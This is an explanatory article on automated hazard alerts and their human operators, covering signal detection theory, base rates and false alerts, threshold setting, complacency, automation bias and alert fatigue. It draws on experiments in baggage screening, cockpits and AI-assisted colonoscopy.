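# AI hazard alerts and human operators: better detection, complacency and alert fatigue

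## What is a hazard alert, and why are so many of them false?

A hazard alert is a signal from an automated system that a danger may be present or coming. Smoke alarms, collision warning systems in cars, intensive care monitors and software that searches X-ray images for weapons all produce them. The system monitors continuously, which people do badly over long periods, and a person decides how to respond to its alerts. People usually catch more hazards with such a system than they would alone, but some stop looking for the hazards it misses or stop responding to its alerts. Psychologists and engineers have spent four decades studying the size and causes of these gains and losses.

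Researchers call this kind of work human–autonomy teaming, in which a person and a partly self-directing system share a task and depend on each other to complete it. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, people will expect an AI teammate, unlike a tool, to anticipate their needs, back them up, keep its goals in line with theirs and report on its progress. An alerting system does little of this, so the word "team" can lead people to expect too much of it. It does meet the simpler test that the National Academies apply to experiments on team performance, which is that the person and the automation need each other to reach a common goal.

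For example, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) simulated baggage screening at a subway checkpoint. Participants had nine seconds to look at an X-ray image of a bag and press one of two keys to report whether it contained a knife, gun, cutter or pair of scissors. A detection aid had already classified the image. In the simplest version, a bar at the bottom of the screen read "Danger" or "Safe", and a red rectangle marked whatever the aid had detected. Participants could accept this advice or overrule it.

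### What a detector gets right and wrong

Forbidden items appeared in 30 of every 100 images. Zhou set the most accurate of three versions of the aid to flag 27 of those 30 (hits) and pass the other 3 as safe (misses). It flagged 7 of the 70 harmless bags (false alarms) and passed 63 (correct rejections). Any detector that gives a yes-or-no answer has these four possible outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of hazards that set off an alert (27 of 30, or 90%), and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe cases that do so (7 of 70, or 10%).

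Errors of both kinds are unavoidable when the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 5 must come from a normal eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading from 10 to 40 can come from either. A doctor or device has to set a threshold somewhere, and any threshold within that range puts some normal eyes above it and some diseased eyes below it.

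Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, separates two things in this picture. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d prime"). For bell-shaped distributions of equal width,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For Zhou's aid, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.56. A detector that does no better than chance has a d′ of zero. The threshold is the place where the detector cuts the scale, that is, the strength of evidence at which it alerts. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same two measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together, so that all three can go on one scale.

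Moving the threshold changes H and F together but does not change d′. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. If radiologists call for further tests whenever they put the probability of cancer above 5%, they might detect 80% of cancers and falsely alarm 20% of healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might detect 95% and falsely alarm 50%. The radiologists are no better at telling who has cancer at the lower threshold (d′ is about 1.7 in both cases). They detect 15 more of every 100 cancers but falsely alarm 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

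People have thresholds too, and often nobody controls them. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians searched them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with another imaging method. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, and that accuracy also differed greatly from base to base.

### Why rare hazards make for false alerts

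H and F describe how the detector behaves when we already know whether a hazard is present. The operator knows only whether the system has given an alert, and so needs two other values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are truly safe. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can form a fair idea of PPV and NPV from experience, but not of H and F. In the subway simulation the PPV is 27 out of 34, or 79%, and the NPV is 63 out of 66, or 95%.

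The PPV depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of cases that contain a hazard. Among N cases there are pN hazards, and the detector flags a proportion H of them, giving pNH true alerts. There are (1 − p)N safe cases, and it flags a proportion F of those, giving (1 − p)NF false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

This is Bayes's theorem applied to an alert. Zhou's 30% is a laboratory base rate. If one bag in 1,000 held a forbidden item, the same aid with the same d′ would have a PPV of 0.9%.

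If a better detector, with H at 95% and F at 5%, checks 100,000 cases of which 100 are hazards, it flags 95 of the hazards and 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which makes 4,995 false alerts. The PPV is 95 out of 5,090, or about 2%. An alert from this detector is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a hazard by H/F, or 19. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to about 1 to 53. Anyone who reads "5% false alarms" on a data sheet and expects 5% of the alerts to be false has confused F with 1 − PPV, which here is 98%.

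The detector's d′ is 3.29. If its owners keep the same sensors and software but raise the threshold until F falls to 0.1%, then z(F) is −3.09 and z(H) must be 0.20, a hit rate of 58%. The table adds a still higher threshold, at which this detector makes the fewest total errors.

| Threshold | Hazards flagged | Hazards missed | False alerts | PPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (F = 5%) | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% | 95.0% |
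| Higher (F = 0.1%) | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37% | 99.86% |
| Fewest total errors (F = 0.009%) | 32 | 68 | 9 | 78% | 99.92% |

Reliability, in the last column, is the share of all the detector's judgements, both alerts and silences, that are correct. It rises from 95% to 99.9% while the number of missed hazards goes from 5 to 42. With hazards this rare, almost every case is safe, so reliability mostly reflects correct silences. A detector that never alerted would be correct 99.90% of the time, which is better than the middle row. The NPV is hardly more informative here, because it falls only from 99.995% to 99.96% as misses increase eightfold. A reliability figure therefore means little without the base rate and the split between misses and false alarms. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) instead uses "reliability" for the percentage of critical events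 that the system flags, which is the hit rate.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. Swets and colleagues cite a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. Its H and F were also 95% and 5%, and it would have given an estimated 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies explosives in about one bag in 95 million. They also cite 1991 estimates for HIV screening of company employees, about 3 in 1,000 of whom carried the virus. Of those who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, six in seven did not have it. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued analytically in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that a car's warning system can combine a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate and still give mostly false warnings, because collisions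 are so rare.

Early warning makes the problem worse because it lowers the system's sensitivity. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied an alert meant to let pilots plan around other aircraft well before any emergency. The further ahead such a system predicts two flight paths, the less certain the prediction is and the more often it will be wrong, whatever the threshold. They note that in some conflict-detection systems for air traffic controllers, well over half of the alarms may be false.

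### Where to set the threshold

Sensitivity depends on the technology, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and a formula exists for choosing it. Swets and colleagues take it from a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The detector should alert whenever the evidence is at least S* times as probable in a hazardous case as in a safe one, where

S* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)].

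The first bracket raises the threshold when hazards are rare, and the second lowers it when a hazard matters much more than an interruption. In the worked example the first bracket is 999. If getting a hazardous case right is worth 999 times as much as getting a safe case right, the brackets cancel, S* is 1, and the low threshold with 4,995 false alerts is the best one. If the ratio of stakes is about 9, the threshold with 100 false alerts is best. If the stakes are equal, the best threshold is the one in the bottom row of the table, which misses 68 of the 100 hazards. A PPV of 2% therefore doesn't prove that a detector is badly engineered. A ratio of 999 may even be modest where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to deal with.

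The formula requires an estimate of both costs, but in practice designers often weigh only one. Onnasch and colleagues describe an "engineering fail safe approach", in which designers tend to set thresholds very low, so that the system errs towards false alarms, because missing an event usually has more severe consequences. Purchasing reinforces this habit. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and that manufacturers were willing to comply.

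The neglected effects of false alarms are real, even if they fall on other people. When one aircraft circles before landing because of a wind-shear alarm, it can strain air traffic control at a busy airport for several hours. Some years before Swets and colleagues wrote, the Federal Aviation Administration had ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they seriously distracted pilots and controllers. Officials were also asking whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The low threshold in the worked example falls far short of that standard, with one true alert in about 54.

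Letting users choose the threshold does not guarantee a good one. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010), 72 industrial engineering students set the threshold of a fault detector in a simulated quality-control task. All knew the base rate of faults and the payoff for each outcome. One group also received the hit and false-alarm rates for each setting, and another received the predictive values. No group set the threshold optimally, though the students who saw predictive values came closest. This fits an older finding that people adjust the threshold too little for probabilities and payoffs, setting it too low when the optimum is high and too high when it is low.

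### Compliance, reliance and how they go wrong

A rational operator would respond to an alert when the expected value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on. Botzer and colleagues write the condition as

PPV × V(hit) + (1 − PPV) × V(false alarm) > PPV × V(miss) + (1 − PPV) × V(correct rejection),

where V is the value of each outcome to the person deciding. At a PPV of 2%, responding pays only if the difference between a hit and a miss is worth more than about 53 times the difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm. At 37% the figure is 1.7. An operator who bears the cost of every interruption may value the outcomes differently from the designer, and may then have reason to ignore alerts that the designer had reason to issue. When the system is silent the same reasoning applies with the NPV.

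The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting as if there is a hazard when the system alerts, from reliance, which is acting as if there is none when the system is silent. In his analysis, compliance should depend only on the PPV, so false alarms should reduce it, while reliance should depend only on the NPV, so misses should reduce it.

Compliance and reliance are behaviours, which makes them easier to measure than trust. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, note that people sometimes report high trust in a system and then choose to do the job by hand. The simplest measures are how often and how fast a person acts on an alert, and how often they check the underlying data when there is no alert. Onnasch and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, using periods with alarms to assess compliance and periods without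 alarms to assess reliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used a stricter method that compares people with their own unaided performance. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which was present half the time. In some blocks of trials a red or green cue came first. From each student's hits and false alarms the experimenters computed the student's own threshold, c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F)), once without cues, once after red and once after green. Then

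compliance = c(no cues) − c(red), and reliance = c(green) − c(no cues).

A value of zero means that the cue did not change the person's readiness to report a target. Compliance was the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as Meyer's analysis predicts. But reliance was affected by the accuracy of red cues. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to green cues either, even though green cues were right 90% of the time. False alarms can therefore reduce both compliance and reliance, although the two are distinct responses.

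The right amount of compliance and reliance depends on the system. Operators can have too much or too little of either, and the literature has several names for these errors.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Experimenters have usually measured complacency by making the automation fail and recording whether the person notices, and how late. Some researchers object that this is circular, since it infers complacency from the missed failure that complacency is supposed to explain. It also counts unlucky operators as complacent, because checking a nearly perfect system only rarely may be sensible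 and will still miss an occasional failure. The alternative is to measure how often people check, for instance by tracking their eyes, and compare that with an optimal rate, which someone has to work out. Questionnaires measure a person's general inclination to be complacent. Merritt and colleagues tested theirs on 475 people online by comparing their answers with how often they said they would monitor automation in imagined situations, and did not measure how often they actually monitored it.

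Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight. It produces omission errors, in which the person misses a hazard because the system did, and commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice. A screener who no longer examines bags marked "Safe" is complacent, while one who examines such a bag, sees something like a blade and passes it because the aid did shows automation bias. Both lead to the same miss, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting errors, though they might by recording where the screener looked. Drnec and colleagues treat both as causes of misuse and hold that inattention is central to each, so the boundary is not sharp. Experimenters can measure automation bias by planting wrong outputs and comparing the errors that follow with those of people who judge the same cases unaided.

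Alert fatigue is a decline in how people respond to alerts when they receive many of them. They ignore or dismiss a growing share, or respond more slowly. Manzey and colleagues use the same signs for the cry-wolf effect, a narrower term that covers only declines caused by earlier false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold increases the number of alerts and reduces PPV at the same time, so a falling response rate alone is not enough to tell whether people are reacting to the number of alerts or to the share that are false. Separating the two requires a comparison that changes one and holds the other fixed.

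### The best threshold for a pair

The formula for S* assumes that the detector acts alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied what happens when a person decides how to respond to an alert, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. They modelled the person and detector as a single system with two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. After an alert, the person may examine the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the detector's threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. They concluded that setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind could greatly improve performance.

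A crude calculation with the earlier numbers shows why workload matters. Suppose a screener has time to examine 200 of the 100,000 cases, examines only those with an alert, in no particular order, and never errs. At the low threshold, the screener examines 200 of the 5,090 alerts and finds about 4 hazards. At the higher threshold, the screener examines all 158 alerts and finds 58 hazards. The low threshold is far worse for this screener, even though the detector catches 95 hazards at that setting. A screener with time for all 5,090 alerts would find all 95 and should prefer the low threshold. Sorkin and Woods also accounted for people looking at the data themselves and changing how they look in response to the detector, which this calculation leaves out.

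Wickens and Colcombe read the analysis as showing that a person with a detector may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare, but their own results suggest otherwise. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while watching a traffic display for conflicts, with the help of an alert. The alert made as many false alarms as misses in one experiment and four times as many in the next. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. One explanation is that when a detector rarely misses, people can stop watching the display while the detector is silent. However, more than half of the simulated events were conflicts, so even the alert prone to false alarms was right 72% of the time in its simple two-state form. Neither experiment tested an alert that is right only one time in fifty.

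## How much do alerts improve detection, and how accurate must they be?

In laboratory experiments, people usually do better with an imperfect alert than without one, provided that the alert is right at least two-thirds of the time. That figure comes from two syntheses of the experiments. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies, by their own count. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) published the second synthesis in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and counted only 16 studies in the first. Both syntheses compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who did the same task unaided. The aided people could always see the raw data and knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes.

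Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of +2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

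Scores of this kind discard information, because a large effect in a small experiment can fail to reach significance and count as zero. Rein and colleagues used Cohen's d instead, which is the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no suitable unaided comparison, and added three others. That left 12 studies with 34 comparisons and the line

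d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. On this line an aid with 80% reliability brings a d of about 1.0. But reliability accounted for only a quarter of the variation in benefit, and when Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the 95% confidence interval for the break-even point ran from 39% to 72%.

The break-even point also depends on just two of the 12 studies, the only ones to find that an aid made anything worse. The same research group ran both, and in both the participants operated a simulated aircraft and were scored on a secondary task. Without these two studies, the data show no harm, so there would be no break-even point to estimate.

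One of the two, by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), also suggests that an aid's effect depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as its overall reliability. Students worked with one of two aids, each 60% reliable. The first caught every hazard but also alerted in 80% of safe cases, and performance with it was far worse than without an aid (d below −2 on both measures). The second never gave a false alarm but caught only 20% of hazards. Performance with it was worse than without an aid on one measure (−1.01) and slightly better on the other (0.37).

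Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between an aid's PPV and its benefit. In one visual search experiment, an aid helped students a great deal (d of 1.0 to 1.8) even though only 23% of its alerts were true. People can apparently benefit from an alert that is usually false, at least for one session of a simple task. However, 23% is the lowest PPV that Rein and colleagues could calculate for any of the 12 studies. Neither synthesis includes a test of an alert with a PPV of 2%, like that of the low-threshold detector in the earlier worked example.

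### Why the rule fails for rare hazards

The detector in the earlier example never alerts, yet it easily passes the 70% test because it is 99.9% reliable. The test can also mislead when a detector does alert. A detector that catches 70% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 30% of safe cases is 70% reliable however common hazards are. When half of all cases are hazardous, as in many experiments, 70% of its alerts are true. When one case in 1,000 is hazardous, only about one alert in 430 is true. The 65% and 70% figures therefore apply to tasks in which hazards are common, and are unsuitable as a standard for smoke alarms or bomb detectors.

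The FAA's Conflict Probe software predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other. Two controllers may share a sector, and only the one who handles flight data saw the software's alerts. The FAA was considering showing them to the radar controller too, but controllers generally thought the software gave too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues did their synthesis to find out how accurate it had to be.

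FAA engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, after shifting flights in time to create conflicts. A conflict meant that two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles of each other sideways and 1,000 feet vertically. The test set held about 17,000 encounters, which included any pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. With the best settings, the program was right about 96.4% of these, far above the break-even point. But most of its correct judgements were silences about aircraft that no controller would have worried about, such as a pair 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues therefore also calculated

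hits / (hits + misses + false alarms),

which gives no credit for correct silences. The program now scored 19.2%, far below the break-even point and even below the lower end of its confidence interval.

The same program thus passes or fails depending on how many correct rejections the evaluator counts. The right number is somewhere in between, because the absence of an alert is useful only in encounters where the controller might otherwise have suspected a conflict. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to identify those encounters. They saw more promise in the PPV, because it doesn't depend on correct rejections and is easy to explain to controllers. The new settings had cut the number of false alerts for each true one from nine to four, but the experiments provided no PPV standard for judging that result.

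They were also cautious because only one of the 12 studies involved air traffic control, and most participants were novices at their task. Novices have a lot of room to improve, but experienced controllers already perform so well that an aid with 80% or 90% reliability might disrupt more than it helps.

### What a weak alarm costs

An operator usually has other work to do, so an alarm should free up attention as well as help catch hazards. Onnasch and colleagues measured both. In a simulated cockpit, 65 students simultaneously held a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four engine gauges for failures. Each of three ten-minute blocks had 16 failures, and students had ten seconds to respond to each one. One group watched the gauges unaided. The other four had a red warning light that never gave a false alarm but caught only 11, 12, 14 or 15 of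 the 16 failures, depending on the group (hit rates of 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%).

The unaided group detected 73% of failures, compared with 91% for the group with the weakest alarm and 96% for the group with the best. All four alarm groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another.

Students with poor alarms compensated by watching the gauges themselves. Assuming everyone acted on every alarm, the group with the weakest alarm caught about 70% of the failures that alarm missed, nearly the rate of the unaided group. The group with the best alarm caught about a third of the failures its alarm missed, though there were only 39 of these. Eye tracking is consistent with this, since students with the weakest alarm looked at the gauges more and more over time, as the unaided students did. The other groups' viewing time stayed steady.

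The extra checking took attention away from the cursor. In the group with the weakest alarm, the average tracking error rose from 118 to 127 units over the three blocks, while every other group improved. Onnasch and colleagues read this as indirect support for a cut-off near 70%. The support is weak, because this group started with the smallest error and its error only rose to the level of the others. In the last block its tracking error was close to that of the unaided group (127 units against 125), and over the whole session it detected 17 percentage points more failures than the unaided group did. However, the weakest alarm did not reduce the need to watch the gauges. The test was also short, at thirty minutes, and Onnasch and colleagues suspect that people could not keep up so much checking for longer.

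### How far people fall short of the best use of an aid

If an aid is more accurate than the person using it, improving on the person's unaided performance is a weak test. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) used a stricter benchmark, which was how well the person and the aid could do together if the person used the aid's judgements perfectly. They analysed data from 108 people who decided whether random-dot images were mostly orange or mostly blue. The dominant colour made up about 52% of the dots. An aid gave its answer first, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time.

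Unaided, participants had a d′ of about 2, while the aid's was 3. When two detectors make independent errors, the best possible combination has

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²),

or about 3.6 here. The aid raised participants' d′ by only 0.54, which left them about 1.0 below the optimum. They would have done better by copying the aid every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven ways of combining the two judgements, from the most to the least efficient.

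| Rule | Shortfall of real participants (d′) |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 1.00 |
| Average both sets of evidence with equal weight | 0.92 |
| Shift your own threshold by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either you or the aid thinks so | 0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | 0.29 |
| When you disagree, defer to the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
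| When you disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 (participants did better) |

The sixth rule came closest, so a designer who knows the d′ of the operator and of the aid can use it to forecast roughly how well the two will perform together. But participants were probably not following this rule, because it predicts that they would agree with the aid much more often than they did. Bartlett and McCarley favour the explanation that people adjust their own threshold in the right direction but not far enough. After the aid answered "orange", participants moved their threshold (c) to −0.54, when the best value was −1.19. After "blue", they moved it to 0.60 instead of 1.19. A model in which each person overrules the aid at their own fixed rate fitted the data about equally well, but only by assuming that these rates were spread evenly from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley found implausible.

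People waste more of an aid's potential benefit when the aid is better. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) reports a later experiment with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% one did not, which fits the break-even estimates. But compared with the best possible result with each aid, people came close with the 60% aid and fell far short with the 96% one. They seem to discount aids heavily whatever their quality, which is reasonable when an aid is barely better than chance but a mistake when it is good.

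Results are no better in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images for a knife with a 93%-reliable aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-toss rule. It made little difference whether the aid answered before or after the image appeared, or how common knives were. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. People helped by a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. The conference abstract *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combined their judgements substantially more efficiently than a person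 with an aid did.

### Why people underuse good aids

An obvious explanation is overconfidence. People would compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 80 students in Tel Aviv, who sorted faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen. Unaided, the students had a d′ of 1.79. Half then got a good aid with a d′ of 2.6, and half a poor one with a d′ of 1.05. Within each half, some learned after every decision whether they had been right.

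| | Good aid (2.6) | Poor aid (1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| d′ with feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| d′ without feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than they had alone. With feedback, they did almost as well as the aid. Students with the poor aid did worse than they had alone, with or without feedback, because they followed it too often.

The overconfidence theory explains little of this. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied on it more (a correlation of 0.31) and performed better, but their confidence in themselves predicted neither. Overconfidence also can't explain why students followed an aid that they trusted less than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the job as teamwork, giving some weight to any aid they are given, even a poor one, but also feeling that they should contribute to the decision,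 even when the aid is better. The experiment did not test this idea directly. If it is right, telling operators which decisions are theirs might help more than telling them how accurate the aid is.

How accurate an aid must be also depends on how good the person already is, which the break-even figures don't take into account. Half of the products were faulty and the poor aid's red and green cues were each right 70% of the time, so its reliability was 70%, exactly Wickens and Dixon's break-even point. It still made the students' performance worse, because their unaided d′ of 1.79 corresponds to about 81% correct. Wiczorek and Meyer believe that the students should have ignored the aid. That was sound advice for people who could not judge how much weight to give it, but an aid less accurate than its user can still be useful in principle. If the aid's errors had been independent of the students'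 and it had shown its evidence instead of only a red or green bar, the best combination of the two would have had a d′ of about 2.1.

Feedback alone is not enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and still fell well short of the ideal. Points for correct answers made no clear difference either. The arithmetic was not too hard, since giving equal weight to their own judgement and the aid's would have worked nearly as well as the ideal weights. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may want to save effort, which would explain why participants who saw how strong the aid's evidence was did no better than those who did not. Outside the laboratory, operators rarely get such prompt feedback, and a screener who passes a bag with a knife in it may never find out.

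### AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy

Dozens of randomised trials have tested live alerts during colonoscopy, with real doctors and patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera for growths called polyps, and removes those called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides whether each mark is worth a closer look.

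The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports results from Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024), who pooled 44 trials. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it, a relative increase of 21% (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%). The average number of adenomas found per examination rose from 0.78 to 0.98. In some trials, doctors examined each patient twice in succession to see what the first pass had missed, and the share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software.

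*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a larger synthesis from 2026, compares products across 48 trials with 38,986 patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose by a relative 26% with ENDO-AID, 18% with CADEYE and 15% with GI Genius. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this ranking is not firm. ENDO-AID and GI Genius may also help doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat polyps that are easy to miss and can become cancerous.

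These gains are larger than the baggage and face-matching experiments might suggest. The task differs in three ways that favour the software. Adenomas are far more common than explosives in luggage, and doctors find at least one in more than a third of patients even without the software's help. The doctor can also check a mark immediately by looking at the same spot again. Finally, a mark can draw the doctor's attention to an unnoticed polyp, whereas people in the dot and face experiments had everything in front of them but found it hard to judge.

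Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily prevent more cancers, because many small adenomas never become dangerous. Advanced adenomas, which are large or look more abnormal under the microscope, carry more of the risk, but the evidence on them is much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, also from 2026, pooled the three trials in less experienced doctors that reported advanced adenomas. The doctors found them in 9.0% of 943 patients with the software and in 9.3% of 939 without it. Because this was only 172 patients in total, the confidence interval runs from 27% fewer to 29% more, so the software might increase, decrease or not change detection of advanced adenomas.

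## What happens to the hazards that the system misses?

An alerting system can help people catch more hazards overall while making them worse at catching the ones it misses. This happened to the students with the best alarm in Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey's cockpit simulation, even though the gauges were on their screens the whole time.

### How attention moves away from the raw data

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how operators divide their attention. An operator who is new to an alerting system usually checks its output against the raw data. If the system is good, nearly every check confirms it. The operator also has other tasks that no machine will do, and so starts to check less often. Nothing bad follows, because the system rarely errs and the operator doesn't see the few errors it makes, so the habit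 grows stronger. When the system does miss a hazard, the operator is looking at something else, or looks at the right display without taking in what it shows. Operators who notice an error check more often afterward.

The process is strongest when the system is highly and consistently reliable and the operator trusts it and has a lot of other work to do. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey thought the shift of attention towards manual tasks might be rational if the system is reliable enough.

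The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the changing one. Some people with the constant routine had one with a low detection rate, which suggests that complacency depends on how consistent a routine is as well as how good it is.

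Participants whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant. This suggests that the malfunctions were not too hard to see. The workload alone was not too heavy either. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people in the same study detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored manually. Detection fell only when people had both an automated monitor and other tasks.

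Gouraud and colleagues suggest that some of the attention that automation frees goes to daydreaming instead of other tasks. They cite a study of pilots flying a simulated landing approach. When the automation was doing more and the pilots had nothing to do, they thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight. The 1993 results don't fit this explanation well, because the people with only one task had the most opportunity to daydream and still did well. But their sessions lasted half an hour, and the results might be different over a night shift in a control room.

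Eye-tracking studies support the attention account. Operators look at the raw data less when automation monitors it than when they monitor it themselves, and those who miss automation errors look at it less than those who catch them. However, looking in the right direction is not enough. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen.

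An alert can also draw attention away from another hazard. Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

### What people miss and what they wrongly accept

*Automation*, Skitka's report for the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment she published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but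 that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly on average. Skitka did not report the rightmost figure in the third row, but it can be calculated from the totals.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
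| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the error. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

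The aid was still useful overall if all events are counted as equally important. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the others. If the events it got wrong had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the rest, the students would have been better off without it.

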